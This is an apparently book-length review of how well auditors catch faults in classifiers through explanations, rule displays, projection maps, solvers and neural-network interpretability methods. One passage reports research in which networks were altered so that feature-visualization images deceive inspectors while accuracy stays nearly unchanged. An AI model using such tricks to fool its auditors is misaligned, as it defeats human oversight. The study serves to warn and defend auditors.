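The largest experiments tested whether people notice when a model gets a case badly wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's arithmetic, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

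The team wanted to know how people would handle an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full amount for each bathroom despite the odd combination, so its price was far too high.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the arithmetic keep people closer to the inflated price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
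| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual apartment | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a sentence pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. The third fits this explanation too, although it differed from the first two in other ways, such as a shorter training phase.

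The results apply only partly to auditing, because the participants were estimating prices rather than checking a classifier, had no special knowledge, and weren't asked to look for a flaw in the model. The experiments are most relevant to an auditor who reviews individual decisions while seeing the classifier's rules. That auditor would do well to look at the applicant first and record a decision before seeing the classifier's. The researchers recommend something similar for people who use models to make decisions, but haven't tested it separately.

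In a medical study closer to classification, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from short case descriptions, with the help of AI predictions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and by 4.4 when the model came with explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. The explanations were images that clearly showed the model relying on the wrong part of the image. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model was responding to low bone density in patients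 over 80.

These clinicians had the domain knowledge that the apartment buyers lacked, but it didn't protect them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a similar result for a tool that helps choose psychiatric drugs, where explanations didn't protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. An auditor whose only task is to look for faults might do better than the clinicians, who were busy with a diagnosis.

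### Finding a faulty model from its charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people whose job includes finding faults. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with either the curves of an additive model or SHAP charts. The team had built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each.

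| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary intervals | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

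Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 problems each, although the counts in the table give 2.6. Both figures are generous because any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a success, and the questions directed people to the right features. The last two problems called for general judgement rather than close reading of a chart. On the other four, the data scientists succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts, or 25%.

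The age problem is the same fault as filling in a missing value with the answer, and it produced a clearly visible spike at 38 on the chart. One participant noticed the spike and explained it away: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the correct charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Only 18% of all participants rated its readiness low. More experienced participants were less prone to over-trust.

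Neither part of the study included a clean model; even the correct charts in the survey described the model with the planted data problems. The results are good evidence that people missed faults, but they don't show how often the same people would have raised false alarms.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found similar over-trust among members of the public in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a classifier that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

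The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus histograms and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed which features the classifier used.

People who saw everything agreed with the classifier 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

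Correll and colleagues chose charts that could not expose the fault, so their experiment gives little evidence about charts that could. They also had no fair classifier for comparison. Some of the 12 might have suspected any such program of racial bias, and the extra charts may have made people less willing to report a problem without making them worse at telling a fair classifier from an unfair one. The practical lesson for an audit is to leave out displays that don't bear on the question, and to print the accuracy of the simplest possible guess next to the classifier's.

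### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues included clean models. They planted three cues in image classifiers: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

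Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. SmoothGrad is a gradient heat map averaged over several noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, clean model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, clean model | Warning, faulty model |
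|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty models. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated them a point lower than the clean ones, which suggests some sensitivity, but their rating of 3 was neutral and would not stop a faulty model from being used. With a warning, only the TCAV group rated faulty models below 3.

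The warning also lowered the median rating of clean models from 4 to 3 among people who saw TCAV or no explanation. With TCAV, clean and faulty models each lost a point, so the warning made people more suspicious without widening the gap between the ratings. We can see this only because people rated clean models too. The medians are crude, however. With a warning and no explanation, people rated faulty models higher than clean ones, which is probably noise.

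The heat maps themselves were partly responsible. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, gradient maps scored 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dog-breed networks, the maps scored higher when the network didn't rely on the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag light up would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

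If an auditor looks only at images without the tag, the maps can't highlight it. On such images, three of the four kinds of heat map differed noticeably between the faulty and clean networks, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. That would help only someone who had a clean network to compare with and knew which difference mattered. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

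An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), used much the same task. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and used heat maps to rate several buggy models and one without bugs. The later study added a comparison between people who knew what to look for and people who didn't, which matters more to an auditor than the choice of heat map.

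### When inspection has found faults

People do find faults by looking. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments after reading their model's coefficients and seeing that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers could learn from the arithmetic that distracted the participants because they were looking for a weakness and had time to think about each number.

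It also helps if the features have plain meanings. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicts deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Anyone can see why, and that the prediction might go wrong if priests changed their visiting habits. The asthma rule was found in a similar way. If the feature had been called "variable 212" or had been a patch of grey pixels, the same weight would probably have meant nothing to anyone.

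People who know the field can object to a feature without being asked. In the prescribing study, several users commented afterwards that the variables listed in the explanations didn't seem physiologically plausible. Such comments are useful leads, but without clean controls nobody can tell how many sensible variables experts would also reject.

The same reservation applies to most of the favourable evidence. Three specialists who tried the program by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found it useful for avoiding over-trust in predictions, but the trial included no planted fault, so it couldn't test whether they would miss one. Published discoveries such as the priest's visit and the photographer's tag show that inspection can work, but not how often it does, because faults that nobody notices don't get published.

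Visual inspection has the best experimental support when the inspector already suspects a particular cue, but even that support is limited to one method and visible cues. Adebayo and colleagues advise heat map users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and compute the map for the class that the cue might predict. TCAV also requires the user to name the concept beforehand. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives participants a similar hint. Its instructions describe a model that mistook snow for a sign of wolves, and participants then mark the concepts that seem irrelevant in two image classifiers.

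An auditor of the loan book can gain the same advantage by talking to the lender's staff before looking at any charts. For each feature, the auditor asks who recorded it, whether the procedure ever changed, and which applicants it left out. An employee may mention that the phone line once took only people whom a branch had turned down. The auditor can then change "phone" to "branch" in a few dozen records and see whether the classifier's decisions change.

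## Too many features or too many rules to look at

Without a specific suspicion, an auditor has to look at every feature and rule, which is only possible when the classifier is small. An auditor who already suspects the phone feature needs just one chart or test.

### How much fits on a screen

Some designers of rule displays have reported how much their programs can show. In his thesis, Han gives limits for three of his own programs, assuming the window doesn't scroll. The last row of the table comes from Ming and colleagues.

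| Program | Features | Records or rules | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CViz | 6 to 12 | About 1,000 records | Axes crowd together and lines overlap |
| CVizT | 6 to 12 | About 500 records | Each record takes one row of the window |
| DTViz | 6 to 20 | About 15,000 records | Each value takes one pixel |
| RuleMatrix | Over 30 drawn, fewer than 20 validated | Over 100 rules drawn, fewer than 60 validated | Readers may lose the overall picture |

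DTViz can display only as many feature values as its window has pixels. A window of 600 by 500 pixels has 300,000 pixels, enough for 15,000 records with 20 features. A modern screen with 8.3 million pixels would hold about 415,000 such records. The larger screen would help CViz less, because its lines would still cross at any resolution. Han rejected scrolling because the display is meant to show the whole distribution at a glance, and scrolling reveals only part of it at a time.

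RuleMatrix's stated limits also exceed what its user study tested. The nine participants read 20 rules about eight features, so there is little evidence about how people cope with 60 rules.

Many classifiers in use have too many rules to inspect one by one. In a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, each path through each tree is a rule. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers ensembles with between 2,126 and 81,000 rules. At ten seconds per rule, reading the largest one would take 225 hours.

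### Counting the combinations

The number of charts grows much faster than the number of features. With d features there are

d(d − 1)/2

pairs, so ten features need 45 two-feature charts. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and 306,936 pairs. For three features at a time, the number is d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6. A hundred features form 161,700 triples, and an auditor who spent ten seconds on each would need about 449 hours, or 11 working weeks.

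The number of possible rules is even larger. Suppose a lender divides each of ten features into five intervals. A rule can require one of the five intervals or ignore the feature, which gives six choices per feature and 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible rules. If a rule can also allow several neighbouring intervals, there are 15 choices per feature and about 577 billion possible rules.

The training data cover very few of the 60 million combinations. Each loan satisfies 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them, because for each feature a combination must either name the loan's interval or ignore the feature. Even if no two of the 800 training loans had any combination in common, they would satisfy at most 819,200, or 1.4%. The classifier will still classify applicants who fit the other combinations, although no past loan shows what should happen to them.

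### A pattern that needs three features

An auditor might hope that a serious fault would leave some trace in the simpler charts. It may leave none at all. In this invented set of 800 loans, each of the eight groups contains 100 loans:

| Application and term | Employees who defaulted | Self-employed who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, three years | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Branch, five years | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
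| Phone, three years | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Phone, five years | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Borrowers defaulted if exactly one or all three of these were true: they applied by phone, their loan had a five-year term, and they were self-employed. Half of the phone applicants defaulted, and so did half of the branch applicants. The rate is also 50% in each group when borrowers are split by loan term or by self-employment. A chart of any two features is just as flat, with a 50% default rate in all four groups. Only someone who looks at all three features together can see that they predict every default.

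Learners that add one condition at a time also miss this pattern, which is called three-way parity. Every possible first condition scores 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 under ELEM2's formula. A neural network or a large forest may still learn the pattern, but an auditor who plotted its outputs against one or two features would not see it.

Real lending data are unlikely to contain perfect parity, but a milder case is quite plausible. Suppose a classifier refuses 20% of applicants in general, but everyone who applies by phone, wants a five-year term and is self-employed. If each of these features independently applies to a tenth of 10,000 applicants, ten people have all three.

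| Group | People | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1,000 | 20.8% |
| Phone and five-year term | 100 | 28% |
| Phone, five-year term and self-employed | 10 | 100% |

The single-feature chart shows almost no change. In the two-feature chart, the refusal rate rises visibly to 28%, but a group of 100 people would have at least that many refusals by chance about 3% of the time. Among 45 such groups, one or two would reach that rate by chance.

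### Maps made by projection

One common response to too many features is to reduce them to a two-dimensional map. Each record becomes a dot, and a program tries to place similar records close together. Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the common methods, plots the records along the two directions in which they vary most. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, use all the features to find which records are close neighbours, then move the dots until those neighbours are near each other on the map. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* reports that t-SNE and UMAP favour local groups at the expense of overall distances, while PCA does the reverse.

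No method can map records with many features onto a flat page and keep all the distances between them. At most three points on a page can all be equally far from each other, but with ten numerical features, as many as 11 records can be. A flat map of those 11 records must show some pairs as more alike than others, even though all the pairs are equally alike. *RNA velocity unraveled*, a paper on gene activity in cells, notes that representing the relations between many points faithfully takes far more than two dimensions, and that maps can suggest relations that aren't in the data.

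Viewers are especially likely to see meaning in the gaps in a map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists three known faults of t-SNE and UMAP. They can exaggerate the differences between clusters, fail to show that one region is denser than another, and suggest gradual transitions that don't exist. Both methods also involve chance. *All the single cells* (2024) points out that a second run gives a different map, and that the distances between groups in a UMAP plot mean nothing.

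Biologists rely heavily on these maps to sort cells by the activity of thousands of genes, but disagree about how useful they are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They call such maps counter-productive for exploring data and recommend projections built to test a specific hypothesis. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but find that they preserve neighbourhoods and classes well enough to be informative.

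Much of the dispute is about what to measure. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* explains that a score based on each record's ten nearest neighbours doesn't necessarily penalise a map that puts distant groups in the wrong places. A score based on the correlation between all distances can be high even if the map loses fine structure.

Both sides agree that distances on the map are unreliable, and this matters most to an auditor. The argument that neighbourhoods on the map can be trusted is also less reassuring for loans than for cells. Unlike cells, which come in distinct types, applicants may differ only by degree, so a map could show borders that don't exist in the population.

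The map can also mislead an auditor who wants to know how the classifier works, because it compares records on all their features, while the classifier may use only three. Two applicants who match on nine features out of ten will probably appear side by side, even if the tenth makes the classifier approve one and refuse the other. The ten people in the last table may be scattered across the map because they share only the three features that get them refused.

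A map can still help the auditor find groups to investigate. If 40 refused applicants form an island on the map, the auditor can rerun the program with other settings and random starts to see whether the island still appears, then check the original features for what the 40 have in common. Shuffling each feature's values separately across applicants removes the relationships between features, so maps of the shuffled data would show how easily the program produces islands without them.

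### Displays that keep every value

The computer scientist Boris Kovalerchuk and his colleagues try to avoid projection. Their general line coordinates draw each record as a figure from which a reader can recover every value. Parallel coordinates belong to this family. In the other members, the axes may be at any angle, bent, or joined end to end.

One method plots each record's features in pairs. A record with Age 45, Score 2.5, Income 30 and Term 5 becomes an arrow from the point (45, 2.5) to the point (30, 5). A record with ten features needs five points and four arrows, compared with ten points and nine lines in parallel coordinates.

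Another version shows how a linear classifier reaches its score. It draws each value as a line segment, tilted by the angle whose cosine is the feature's weight, so that the segment extends to the right by weight times value. For weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the angles are about 37 and 60 degrees. A record with the values 0.5 and 0.6 moves 0.4 to the right and then another 0.3, so its path ends at its score, 0.7. A vertical line at the cut-off separates the two predicted classes, and the reader can see which features moved the record past it.

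Kovalerchuk and colleagues claim that such displays are lossless, which would mean that the patterns an auditor sees are not artifacts of projection. Users can look for rules by marking areas crossed only by lines from one class.

In the parity example, each arrow could run from the loan's application channel and term to the borrower's employment and outcome. The 800 loans would then form eight arrows of 100 loans each. One arrow from "branch, three years" would lead to "employee, repaid" and another to "self-employed, defaulted". The outcomes would be swapped for "branch, five years". A careful reader could work out the whole pattern from this one chart, but not from any set of ordinary two-feature charts.

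However, the display is lossless only for a single record. Suppose one record runs from point P through Q to R, and another from S through Q to T. The picture would look the same if the first ended at T and the second at R. With ten features per record, 1,000 records need 4,000 arrows, many of which will meet or cross. An image of 784 pixels needs 391 arrows, so 1,000 images need 391,000, more than the number of pixels in DTViz's window.

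The order of the features matters too. The parity pattern was easy to read because its three features and the outcome shared one arrow. If the same three features were scattered through a set of 100, the auditor would have to try different arrangements until they shared an arrow, and 100 features form 161,700 possible triples.

### Showing 80 rules out of thousands

Each rule in a tree ensemble is readable, but there are too many to inspect. The trees in a random forest vote, while in boosting each new tree is trained mainly on the errors of the earlier ones. Either way, an applicant matches one rule in every tree, so a forest of 200 trees bases each decision on 200 rules. An absurd rule in one tree changes a decision only if the vote is close or other trees contain similar rules.

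RuleExplorer, a program by Li and colleagues, shows 80 rules at a time in a matrix like RuleMatrix's. It chooses rules that together closely reproduce the ensemble's predictions, but it also favours unusual rules. It identifies these with a logistic regression that predicts a rule's class from its conditions. If the regression gives a rule's actual class a probability of 15%, the rule's anomaly score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The designers accepted a loss of up to 1% in fidelity to the ensemble in order to show more of these unusual rules.

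The program assigns every hidden rule to the most similar one on display. When the user selects some rules and zooms in, it chooses another set of up to 80 from that neighbourhood. Li and colleagues tested the top level on 12 ensembles and gave the competing methods 80 rules as well. Five of the results were:

| Data | Ensemble | Rules in the ensemble | Fidelity, RuleExplorer | Fidelity, RuleMatrix |
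|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Random forest | 7,085 | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Wine quality | Boosted trees | 7,474 | 83.5% | 80.7% |
| Abalone | Random forest | 23,500 | 83.9% | 82.4% |
| Obesity | Boosted trees | 30,458 | 94.7% | 83.9% |
| Dry beans | Boosted trees | 52,455 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

RuleExplorer had the highest fidelity on 11 of the 12 ensembles and tied for highest on the other. But on the wine data, its 80 rules gave a different prediction from the ensemble for about one test case in six. Li and colleagues point out that users can still reach the hidden rules by zooming in, but in the credit card forest each visible rule stands for about 88 hidden ones on average, and the user has to guess which neighbourhood of rules is worth opening.

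A bank account manager and a data scientist tried the program on that forest, which had learned from the same 690 Australian applications as Han's users. The manager noticed a common rule that was often wrong. It covered applicants who had no job, no income and a history of default but were labelled "approved" in the data. He changed their labels to "rejected", and accuracy after retraining rose from 83.6% to 86.2%.

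The manager then sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants and covered just one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The next one approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driving licence. Most of them also had an income and no earlier defaults, which the manager took to be the real reason for their approval. Of the 20 highest-scoring rules, he and the data scientist attributed two to wrong labels and 16 to spurious associations. They corrected the labels, generated extra training cases, and reached 88.6% accuracy.

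Finding apparent faults in 18 of 20 rules is impressive for a display. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence. About two-thirds of the 500 test cases were synthetic, and the data scientist and the manager had labelled those together. Retraining on labels that the manager had changed would tend to improve agreement with the manager, whether or not the new labels were right. For example, the manager changed the 18-year-old's label to "rejected", although the mistake might have been in the age or the work history.

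In another trial, a stock trader examined 81,000 rules that predicted whether share prices would rise, fall or stay stable. One rule predicted a rise for banks whose other figures all pointed to a stable price. Banks had grown during the period covered by the training data, but not in the later test period, so being a bank was a spurious cue, much like the one in the phone rule. Removing the industry feature raised accuracy on banks from 48.9% to 51.2%, and overall accuracy from 56.3% to 56.5%.

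Six experts said in interviews that they liked the program, but Li and colleagues have not yet compared it with other displays in a user study. Nobody in the trials read a random sample of the remaining rules, so the number of faults the anomaly score missed is unknown.

### Grouping rules and trees

*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022) narrows down the rules and maps those that remain. The program trains ten random forests and ten boosted ensembles, each with at most 20 trees. A machine learning expert picks the best models and features, and the program draws every remaining rule as a dot on a UMAP plot. The program describes each rule by the lowest and highest values the rule allows for each feature, so rules about six features have 12 dimensions. A domain expert then compares selected rules on parallel coordinates and decides which to keep.

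In their user study, most participants explored the rules and answered the questions satisfactorily. This is evidence that people can operate the program, but asking them to find a planted fault would be a harder test. The objections to UMAP also apply here, since a gap between two groups of dots doesn't necessarily mean that the rules differ much. The design also makes some rules easy to overlook. A dot is larger if its rule covers more training cases and fainter if those cases belong to mixed classes, so a rule that covers few people and is often wrong about them appears as a small, pale dot.

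Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, group whole trees instead. They compare two rules with the same class by how far their intervals overlap on each feature:

distance = 1 − (length of the overlap ÷ length of the longer interval)

If one rule covers incomes from 20,000 to 40,000 and another covers 30,000 to 50,000, the overlap is 10,000 and the distance on income is 0.5. The distance between two rules is the average of their distances on each feature. To compare two trees, the program matches each rule in one tree with the closest rule in the other and averages the distances between the matched rules.

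For each group of similar trees, the program picks the most central tree as the representative. It matches every rule in the group to the most similar rule in the representative and draws the matched rules on top of each other, so the bands that many rules share look darkest. Another chart shows which features the trees test at each depth. On data about glass types, these charts showed that two groups of trees always tested barium first, while a third relied on a mixture of features.

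Two domain experts tried the program on the glass data. Both could name the most important features, judge the forest's overall performance and find the class it misclassified most. They found several possible reasons for a common misclassification but were unsure whether they had enough information. The less experienced expert didn't know how to judge how well the groups represented the forest, which an auditor would need to know before relying on the groups. The program can handle many trees but not many features, because it uses colours for both features and classes.

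### How a rare rule disappears

Sondag and colleagues warn that summarising a forest as a single tree can hide rare but meaningful paths, and they designed their groups to avoid this. Their display keeps every rule, but it can still make a rule practically invisible.

Suppose 41 rules about ten features refuse applicants. Forty apply to incomes below 20,000 and one applies to incomes above 80,000, but their conditions on the other nine features are identical. The distance between the high-income rule and each of the others is 1 on income, the largest possible, but averages 0.1 over the ten features. If the representative tree has no closer match, the program places the high-income rule with the other 40. On the income axis, that rule adds a band one fortieth as dark as the band for low incomes. Hardly anyone would notice the faint band, although a rule that refuses people for earning too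 much ought to alarm any lender.

RuleExplorer would probably give this rule a high anomaly score, because high incomes usually go with approval. But some harmful rules look ordinary. A rule that refuses part-time workers with low incomes resembles many other refusals, even if nearly everyone it covers is a woman. The score measures how far a rule departs from the ensemble's usual logic, so it can't detect a fault in that logic. For example, if hundreds of rules link phone applications to default, none of them is an anomaly.

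Reading rules at random is a poor substitute. If one of 7,085 rules is harmful, a random selection of 80 has a 1.1% chance of including it. Even with 20 harmful rules in the forest, the chance of seeing at least one is only about 20%. The auditor can improve the odds by sorting the rules by their effect on people, such as the share of women among those each rule rejects, instead of by similarity.

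### Searching for a counterexample

When an auditor can state exactly what a classifier must never do, a program can search for a case in which it does. A lender might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. Here is a small forest of three trees, in which the majority decides:

- Tree 1 refuses anyone with an income below 20,000.
- Tree 2 refuses anyone with an income above 60,000 who wants a five-year term.
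- Tree 3 refuses anyone with a fair credit history.

The only cuts on income are at 20,000 and 60,000, so the forest treats everyone within an income band alike. With three bands, two terms and two credit histories, there are 12 kinds of applicant, and a program can check them all. For an applicant with fair credit and a five-year term, it finds a violation:

| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Decision |
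|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40,000 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 70,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Raising this applicant's income from 40,000 to 70,000 changes the loan decision from approval to denial. Someone reading the trees might find the second one odd, but it causes this fault only when Tree 3 votes the same way.

In a forest of 200 trees with about 35 rules each, there are roughly 10³⁰⁹ ways to pick one rule per tree. Most of these combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying given constraints) can discard huge numbers of them at once. The solver may find an applicant who breaks the requirement or prove that none exists. It may also run out of time, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of trees, and then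 the auditor learns nothing about the cases it didn't reach.

The search works better than visual inspection when the fault is rare, depends on several features or arises from many trees together. It doesn't need past cases that show the fault. If the faulty region contains one in a million possible applicants, testing 10,000 random applicants has only a 1% chance of hitting it, but a solver that finishes will find it. The search also runs on the ensemble itself, so the auditor doesn't have to worry about how faithfully 80 selected rules represent it.

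The solver's answer, like TREPAN's made-up cases, may describe a person who could not exist, unless the auditor adds constraints that rule such people out. The requirement can also be wrong. If a lender has good reason to treat very large incomes on an application as a sign of fraud, the violation in the table may be intended.

Most importantly, somebody has to think of a requirement before a solver can check it. The stock trader had no reason to ask about banks until he saw the rule. He could then have used a solver to find every case in which changing only the industry to "bank" turns the prediction into a rise. A display helps people find such questions, even if it shows only 80 rules. But both methods depend on features that people can name, and nobody can write a sensible requirement about the brightness of a single pixel.

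## Looking inside large neural networks

An image classifier receives pixels, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model is also a kind of classifier, because it picks the next token from a fixed vocabulary and repeats this until its reply is complete. Each unit between the input and the output produces a number, called its activation. Unlike the columns of the loan book, these units have no meanings assigned by a person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a single unit typically performs several unrelated functions, perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has units.

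A chart of every activation for every input would be accurate, but nobody could read it. The auditor therefore must choose what to draw before looking at anything, and that choice can create patterns in the chart that don't come from the network.

### Images made to excite a unit

A program can find out what a unit in an image classifier responds to by generating an image that activates it strongly. The program starts from random noise, then calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats these two steps many times. Suppose a unit's activation is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If both pixels start grey, at 0.5, the program brightens the first and darkens the second until the first is white and the second is black.

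For a unit in the last layer that signals feathers, the result may be a picture full of feathers. In 2017, Olah and colleagues used such images to describe the layers of Inception-V1, an image classifier. They described some layers as responding to textures and others as responding to parts of objects.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether these images show how a network handles photographs. If they do, an image synthesised for the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in Inception-V1 on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored about 0, so the network processed a synthesised cat no more like a photograph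 of a cat than like a photograph of a different class. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat in unusual colours. But the low scores continue into the middle layers, where the network should be responding to paws and ears. Geirhos and colleagues tested only units in the last layer, because each of those has a known class to compare with. An auditor would more often want to know about the hidden units, which have no known class.

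Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the images no longer showed what the units respond to in photographs. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images, with 99.5% accuracy, and sends on a different signal for each. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs then produces an image of a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a second network produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy. They don't know whether any company would do this, but they advise outside auditors not to rely on the images.

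Even in a network that was not designed to mislead inspectors, the image that activates a unit most strongly reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Suppose two units respond to a single brightness x between 0 and 1, and one outputs x while the other outputs x¹⁰. White activates both units most strongly and black activates both least. At a brightness of 0.8, however, the first outputs 0.80, near its maximum, and the second outputs 0.11, near its minimum.

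Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any method of predicting a unit's activation from the two images that activate it most and least, there is a possible unit with those same two images for which the prediction is wrong, on some input, by at least half the distance between the unit's lowest and highest activations. Always guessing the midpoint, without looking at the images, is never wrong by more than that. The images become reliable only if the user already knows that the unit is extremely simple, such as a linear function of one input. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how misleading the images are for ordinary trained units. The comparison with photographs is better evidence on that.

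The resulting advice is to use synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a theory about it, and to look at real examples alongside them. Users of the method had already accepted part of this. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such images would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on their own, and later recommended combining them with real examples.

### One unit, three meanings

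Real examples can also mislead. The usual procedure is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a unit, and look at the top ten or so. If these inputs have something in common, the unit seems to represent it.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language network that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The Quora questions that most activated unit 221, one of those numbers, were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. An auditor with only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the unit, but that meaning would have depended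 on the collection.

The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top-scoring sentences or random ones. Some sets came from single units and others from random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% |
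| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as real units did, so a pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences receive similar numbers and form clusters. The sentences furthest in any direction often come from the same cluster, so they have something in common whichever direction the auditor chose. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, with different clusters at its edges. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

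The remedy is to repeat the search on several data sets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also relies on top-scoring examples, but argues that its units are less exposed to the illusion because each is associated with predicting one particular token. Its examples also come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit activated most strongly in only one kind of text. If a lender used a language model to read applicants' letters, an auditor could compare the top letters from different years and branches before naming a unit. The random directions are also a useful control and take almost no extra work to add.

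### Sparse autoencoders

If units don't correspond to concepts, combinations of units might. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for such combinations. It receives the activations of one layer, written as a list of numbers x, and learns to rebuild them as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

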